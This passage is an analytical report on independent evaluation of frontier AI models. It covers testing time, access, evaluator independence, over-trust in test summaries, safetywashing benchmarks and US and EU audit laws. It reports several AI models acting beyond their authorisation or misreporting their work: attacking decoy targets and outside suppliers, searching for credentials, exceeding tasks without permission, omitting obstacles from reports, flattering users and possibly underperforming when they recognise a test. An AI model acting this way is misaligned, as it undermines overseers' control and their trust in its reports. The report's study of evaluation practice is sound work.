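SecureBio accepted and disclosed such terms when it tested GPT-6 Astra. As NPR reported, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before public release, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four business days.

The 20-day figure is evaluators' professional judgement rather than a measured threshold, and evaluators naturally want more time. Still, four days is only a fifth of that, and other evaluators have had similarly short periods. SecureBio had early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. AISI spent three working days on its sabotage tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to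 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

Short testing periods weaken some conclusions more than others. If testers find in four days that a model can do something dangerous, that finding is as good as one made after four months, but a null result after four days of elicitation is much weaker evidence. Short periods also rule out some kinds of study, such as the laboratory trial with novices, which ran for eight weeks.

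According to AISI, France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time first work out which results would affect the decision. This helps them use four days well, but the tests they drop may still be important. Companies could also allow more testing after a limited release, as when SecureBio assessed the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol while only selected organisations could use the model.

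Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in a hurry because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down a short testing period may get no access at all, and the company can release its model either way.

### What access allows an evaluator to conclude

More time with the wrong version of a model doesn't help much, as SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI provided the version it expected to launch and a "railfree" version, which had no safety filters and had not learned to refuse requests. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The launch version refused, while the railfree version usually found a way past one commercial screening program. The method was already known and would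 be inconvenient in practice.

SecureBio needed to test both versions. The launch version refused this request, so SecureBio needed the railfree version to learn what somebody who got round the refusal could do. But testing the railfree version alone would not have shown whether ordinary customers could get the model to do the same. In a separate test of safeguards after the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

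Access to a model's written reasoning lets evaluators look for signs that it recognised a test, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also fine-tune it to see whether a hidden ability comes back, weaken its internal signals of test awareness, or estimate very rare failures with the method of Angell and colleagues. An evaluator who can only prompt the model through the developer's interface learns little from a clean result about what a state agency could do with stolen weights.

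Some risks depend on how a company uses its models as well as on the models themselves. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, so even a thorough test of the company's public products would not have covered that model. To assess such risks, evaluators need to know which models the company uses internally, what those models can reach and how staff respond to alerts. They also need records of what the models have done, and permission to talk to the staff who supervise the models.

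Companies have reasons to limit access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and internal records contain trade secrets and personal data. Evaluators also need to keep their prompts secret, because a developer could train on any it saw. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to protect both sides. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google was not allowed to see. The method relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a processor provides cryptographic proof of what software it is running. The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, and the pilot could not verify some things. Even so, it suggests that a company can have its model evaluated without handing over the weights or seeing the evaluator's questions.

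### Money, access and conflicts of interest

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies let it use their products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with the companies. METR's reports would be less useful without early access, and a company that disliked a report could choose not to invite METR back.

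A more conventional conflict arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators in the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large firms, and bad findings about Anthropic could make those tools harder to sell. NPR reports that the companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. There is no evidence that it has affected any finding, but the arrangement appears to fail a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

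AEF-1 also has gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest with those of medical and scientific journals. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or hope to start one next month. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

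Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist did not require it. He also cites a METR report that covered OpenAI. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on that report, and its checklist did not mention this.

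He also points out that the standard forbids the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. It does require disclosure of a competitor's stake. That disclosure rule could matter for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. Such a stake might make an assessor too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, though the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

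The criticism is polemical, but a few more questions on the checklist would easily close most of the gaps. Banning everyone with a recent tie would do more harm, because people who have worked inside an AI company often know best where to look. Disclosure avoids that problem, but it doesn't address the wish to be invited back, since every evaluator that relies on voluntary access has the same conflict.

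### Public money and government institutes

Evaluators would depend less on the AI companies they assess if their funding came from another source. Charitable funding has helped, but it is unpredictable and too small, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The article proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Evaluators would still rely on the industry for money, though not on the particular company they were assessing, so their independence would depend heavily on who ran the fund.

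Governments can also pay evaluators. The European Commission, which doesn't sell AI models, chose a consortium that includes SecureBio to help it monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more accessible. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests, build new ones and compare models' performance with that of experts.

Government institutes such as AISI also do not have to sell their services to AI companies. They can build expensive simulations, employ specialists and handle secret information about weapons, which few nonprofits can do. But AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and its short test of Opus 4.6 shows that public funding does not guarantee enough time.

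Governments can also change an institute's priorities. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says the group was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has refocused on the science of evaluation. Better measurement helps safety work, but a network that concentrates on methods may leave others to decide whether a particular model is safe.

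### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar pledge. In its letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum said that evaluators in such arrangements should have the same access as highly privileged staff and be able to speak to relevant employees in private. It also said they should control their own reports, subject only to limited redactions, and be protected against retaliation. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

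On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

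Other researchers had similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which could reveal doubts that staff would not raise in an arranged interview (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. The industry has indeed not agreed on any, but the forum had published its proposed conditions two months earlier.

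The timing of publication is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It would be harder to justify if the company released the model while the findings were still private.

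Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible assessors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That judgement is fair on the published terms. The two companies' arrangements have opposite weaknesses. Accenture has broad access to Anthropic but does other business with it, while OpenAI's assessors are AI safety specialists with narrower access.

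### Why access is not evidence

Even full access would not settle whether a model is safe. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, makes this point in its title. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had unusual access but limited means of turning what they saw into reliable findings. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

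Access produces evidence when evaluators use it to answer a definite question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in how its work is scored. Such a review could find that a test misses a behaviour it is supposed to catch. That finding would show which of OpenAI's conclusions need more support. Goodfire's stated purpose is broader. It will use its software to monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This may make the models safer, but it is closer to helping with development than to checking a claim.

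### Repeating the tests

Transluce's review is about as close as the field usually comes to replication before a release. OpenAI's four assessors work on different aspects of safety, so most of their findings will not confirm or contradict each other. Apollo and AISI both examined early versions of Opus 4.6 but used different scenarios, so their differing experiences can't show whether either team's result would hold up if repeated.

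Several of the problems above make replication harder. A second team may not have time to repeat an evaluation before release, and afterwards the early version or the version without guardrails may no longer be available. Private test questions protect against leaks but prevent outsiders from running the same test. Reports with little detail leave out the settings another team would need, and the studies of scaffolds found that those settings can change a score by tens of percentage points.

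The Frontier Model Forum's list of purposes for outside assessments includes confirming a developer's own evaluations, adding independent methods and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Developers could make confirmation easier by keeping the tested version available and giving two teams the same task. NIST's programme offers something similar for its three subjects, because every model runs on the same data and NIST publishes the results.

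### How far the field has come

The field is very young and has arguably improved quickly. When Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023, the government testing institutes and their network did not yet exist. But in October 2024, speakers at a workshop of American universities were still calling for standard practices and shared terms, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected, and offered grants of up to $5 million to improve them.

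By the end of 2026, evaluators had a shared standard, the network had published joint guidance, and the first outside assessors were working inside AI companies. Evaluation organisations had also grown. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop held by the European Union's AI Office on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. Published audits of faulty benchmarks can also be a good sign, since a field that hid its errors would look more reliable than it was.

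This progress makes "immature" too blunt a description of some parts of the field. But most of it is in things evaluators and governments can do by themselves, such as writing standards and hiring staff. Conditions that need a company's consent have improved less. Participants in the 2024 workshop also asked for legal protection for outside evaluators, and two years later the forum was still asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits in its letter. The models have also improved, so a test suite or a week of access that was adequate in 2024 may not be adequate now.

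| Condition | Progress by late 2026 | Main weakness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | Published audits, private test questions | Frequent errors, too few long or very hard tasks | Adequate for many weaker models, poor for the strongest |
| Common reporting | AEF-1 checklist, joint guidance from governments | No agreed template, sparse system cards | Early but improving |
| Access | Versions without safeguards, first embedded evaluators | Little access to weights, companies set the limits | Uneven |
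| Time | Evaluators disclose how long they had | Days, where evaluators often want at least four weeks | Poor |
| Independence | Disclosure of conflicts, some public funding | Evaluators need companies to invite them back | Weak outside government |
| Replication | Shared tests in a few subjects | Private questions, temporary model versions, different scopes | Rare before release |

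## How over-trust misleads developers

Even a thorough evaluation can mislead the company that relies on it, because people tend to leave out the caveats when they pass a result on. The tester knows how narrow the test was, but the executive who approves a release may see only one line in a summary.

### From a finding to a release

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra show how a summary can drop a qualification. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company built a test to see whether a model would cheat when given a nearly impossible hacking task. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the hidden data in nearby infrastructure that the model was not allowed to attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked this decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and that Astra never did.

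OpenAI's launch announcement supports the claim that Astra is the company's most aligned model with a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. The announcement omits the card's warning that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on what it may do, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard hacking tasks. The card's change log shows that OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits on 9 September, six days after the release.

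Someone who read only the announcement would also miss a less favorable result on much the same question. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs.

A good overall figure in a summary can also hide a bad result. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview at the top of the card reports that the flags roughly halved, but it omits a result given further down, that Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, which is how the agents got into Hugging Face in July.

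The company then compares the summary with a threshold in its safety framework, a published policy on which results require which safeguards. This comparison reduces a range to a yes or a no. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 18 of 100. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 27 per cent, so the true rate may well be above 20 per cent, but the company records the model as below the threshold.

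Few AI companies define their risk thresholds precisely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Still, a vague threshold makes it easier for a company that wants to release a model to read a borderline result as a pass.

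Finally, developers treat passing an evaluation as the reason to release a model. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the usual argument that if a model can't do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to make this case. Because the argument rests on low scores, it has all the weaknesses of a null result.

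Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in the same article that arguments from inability would fail within a year. For hacking, at least, they no longer work for the strongest models. OpenAI could not argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous, so it relied on safeguards and on evidence that the model behaved well. The system card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs. It explains that OpenAI is still confident in deploying Astra because, in its alignment tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

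That reasoning has two weaknesses. A model can be better than its predecessor without being safe enough. The alignment tests are also propensity tests, the kind whose results are least reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI did have another protection, because it also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra has access to tools.

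### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given a clear account of trusting its own tests too much. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

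The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

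Before the release, the update went through four kinds of review. Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, were run on fixed sets of prompts and generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked for harm by malicious users. In a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new version. Finally, in a less formal review that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

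These testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related subjects. The company therefore had to decide whether to act on the favourable numbers or on a few colleagues' unease. It released the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

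The user trial was also a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the model's new training reward. If people rate flattering answers highly, a model that learns to flatter will do well in such a trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence came from staff impressions and user trials looked good. It planned to let volunteers try updates early and to explain known limitations with each update.

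Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, and a company that stopped every time testers felt uneasy might release very little. But OpenAI could have treated the unease as a reason to investigate further. Spending a few days finding out what felt wrong would have been much less damaging than a public withdrawal.

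### Training and choosing models to pass

When a model's release depends on a test score, developers have a reason to raise the score, which may then stop measuring what it used to. In a well-known case from the car industry, American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. The laboratory results that regulators had trusted were accurate for the test but understated emissions on the road.

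A developer can accidentally get a result similar to the one Volkswagen's engineers got by cheating. If training rewards good behaviour in scenarios that resemble the tests, a model may learn to behave well only in such scenarios.

Merely choosing between versions can have the same effect. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations, and tests each in 100 independent scenarios. Each version has a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 76 per cent. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the problem will appear to be solved, although the model still misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations.

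A test built from an older model's failures exaggerates how much its successor has improved. If two equally safe models each fail on 5 per cent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated, the older model will score zero on a test made up of its own failures, while the newer one will score 95 per cent. Several comparisons in Astra's system card have some of this bias. OpenAI wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) by attacking earlier models, and acknowledges that those models should be expected to score lower.

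Developers can guard against these problems by testing on material not used in training or selection. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also built some of the alignment tests only after Astra finished training. For the decoy test, it reports that it did not train Astra on similar traps, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

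A fresh test can also confirm a result that looks too good. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. OpenAI could establish that the high score reflected a real ability only because it had questioned the score and tested the model again.

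### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise without any safety work if the test mostly measures general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in benchmarks that researchers used to measure safety. They defined safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They adjusted each benchmark's results to the same average and spread, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.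 A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −100 per cent means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
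| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy test | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore about as closely tied to general ability as tests designed to measure it. A company could raise its score on either by training a larger model and report the gain as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so good results in mathematics and coding would have been no reassurance about the GPT-4o update.

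Ren and colleagues also found that a warning from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. Some questions in the BBQ bias benchmark have answers stated in the text, and its creators included these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the questions with stated answers had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

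An improvement on a safety benchmark can be worthwhile even if scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, even if it improved by becoming more capable. But the same gain in ability may also make the model more useful to a criminal, and the benchmark does not measure that. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

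The models in that study are now more than two years old, and newer results for agents are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides whether each is safe. The models' ability to tell safe from unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge results appear to track capability therefore depends on which of these measures a developer reports.

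A worse fault of R-Judge's headline number is that a program can beat some real models by answering "unsafe" every time. The number is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so the program would catch all of them, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower than that.

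On AgentHarm, another of the four, low ability can look like safety. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a better safety score than one that succeeds. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records in R-Judge. After adjusting for general knowledge, however, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks. This estimate comes from 19 models and its plausible range is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but it suggests that some safety scores measure more than capability.

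*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. If so, developers should worry more about an agent as its capability score rises.

### When developers erred on the side of caution

Developers sometimes use a precautionary threshold, which means they add safeguards unless their tests can rule a danger out. Several companies did this for biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI did it for hacking in 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out an entire new attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

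Soon after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, it encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all its tool use, and paused any work that did not comply with the new rules. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

A precautionary threshold makes over-trust in a capability test less dangerous, because an unclear result leads to more protection. But the company must still trust its tests of that protection. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the level, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model at the same level, to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra has the safeguards that OpenAI built for Astra, so if the tests of those safeguards missed a weakness, that weakness now affects many more people.

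OpenAI has also held back a finished model because of poor test results. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. The model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

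The model had also become less likely to give up when a task became difficult, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The decision to pause the release fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let problems such as deception block a release. It also had a commercial cost, since the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

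OpenAI released the next version on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the thezvi blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its work inaccurately. The news reports gave no scores for GPT-6.1, so they do not show whether GPT-6.2 was much better or OpenAI accepted a fault it had recently rejected.

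### Dismissing an alarming result

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a bad result as an artefact of the test, though that explanation is sometimes correct. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI acknowledges that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

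A model can be wrong about what is real, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 was when it published a harmful software package. A model's belief that a target is fake therefore does not protect anyone if the target is real.

Changing the suspected cause and rerunning the test can settle such a dispute. One possible explanation for Astra's attacks was that its instructions did not mention the internet. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to two in 500. Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the attacks, but not all. AISI is running further experiments on whether Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour.

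Developers should also apply the same doubts to good results. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about how it was being tested especially often in the decoy test, mostly wondering whether the task was deliberately impossible. Anyone who discounts AISI's 60 attacks because Astra suspected a simulation should discount Astra's perfect score on the decoy test for a similar reason.

Readers can also be too suspicious of test results. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The post on thezvi suggests that the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, but the two sets of tests may have measured different skills. Testing a model for dangerous skills would be pointless if a low score were always taken as proof that it was hiding them,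 because no result could then count in its favour.

### How much of this is documented

Only the GPT-4o case has an inside account, and that account comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI says that it had favourable results and a warning from its staff, and that it followed the results. For Astra, the published documents show that a public announcement left out caveats, but the people who approved the release may have read all of them. It is reasonable to infer from how large organisations work that executives at AI companies decide from summaries with the caveats removed, but the evidence above does not establish how often this happens.

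The research is also indirect. Ren and colleagues showed that some benchmarks could mislead a developer, but they gave only a few examples, such as Google DeepMind's, of this happening. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines the gap between claims and evidence in academic papers about model capabilities, not in companies' decisions.

None of these studies measures over-trust, which would require comparing how confident people are with how confident they should be, given the evidence. Researchers could give one group of managers a full evaluation report and another a one-line summary of it, then ask both groups how likely the model is to misbehave after release and whether they would release it. If the summary group was more confident, the difference would show how much the missing caveats mattered. To learn whether either group was too confident, the researchers would have to use models already in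 service, so they could compare the managers' answers with how the models behaved after release.

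## How over-trust misleads policymakers

Policymakers are usually even further from the tests than the executives who approve a release. Legislators seldom have time to read a long system card, so they rely on news reports, officials' briefings and companies' own summaries. New laws will not always give them more detail. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The act's list of required contents omits the number of trials, the uncertainty of the results and the testers' assumptions. Companies must also publish yearly audit reports, but they can first remove trade secrets and security details, and they send state officials a copy with the same redactions.

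### Warning, permission and compliance

A policymaker can use an evaluation result as a warning, as permission or as proof of compliance, and these uses need different evidence.

Warnings require the least evidence, because a false alarm wastes only some time and money. If a model takes over a simulated network once in 20 attempts, officials have good reason to ask for more tests or to urge companies to update their software.

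Before letting a company release a model or deciding to leave the whole field unregulated, officials need evidence that harm is unlikely when models are actually used. A test that finds no dangerous ability helps only if the testers tried hard to elicit that ability, ran enough trials, and accounted for the tools, users and defences involved in actual use.

Policymakers can mistake proof that a company kept its safety commitments for proof that its model is safe. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if it gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 harmful prompts. An auditor can confirm from the logs that the company kept its promise, yet the model may still give a harmful answer to one in 175 similar prompts. A minister who hears that the company passed its audit may assume that the model is safe and permit its release on that basis.

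### What the rules make depend on a test

Most current rules require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes California's and New York's laws on the most capable models this way, along with parts of the European Union's AI Act.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and to reduce the risks. The Act's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree not to release a model that fails them. They also agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Of the rules compared here, the code comes closest to making release depend on evaluation results.

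In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, and it went significantly further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

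NPR nevertheless reported in 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluation of AI models. That is correct despite the Illinois audit requirement, because the auditor has to check the company's compliance but does not have to test a model. Companies must describe their approach to using outside evaluators to assess risks, and disclose how far those evaluators were involved. On a plain reading, a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that.

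Much of the audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly made these voluntary promises enforceable by penalising companies that break them, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Vague promises are also easier to keep than precise ones, and a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as lies about test results, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, including honest and reasonable mistakes about what those results prove.

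California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026. The governor's office called them the nation's first standards for independent audits, Richard Ramos reported, but neither law requires developers to be audited. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The other creates a public register of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from seeking one for 12 months afterwards.

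The audits that the California laws cover examine a company's internal controls and procedures. An earlier version of SB 813 defined them as checks on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for matters such as safety and reliability (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). People who rely on summaries can easily miss such changes. For example, the tracking site GovBuddy's page on the final law has a summary that describes a state AI commission the legislature had dropped (*SB 813*, 2026). The summary is marked as verified on 15 September.

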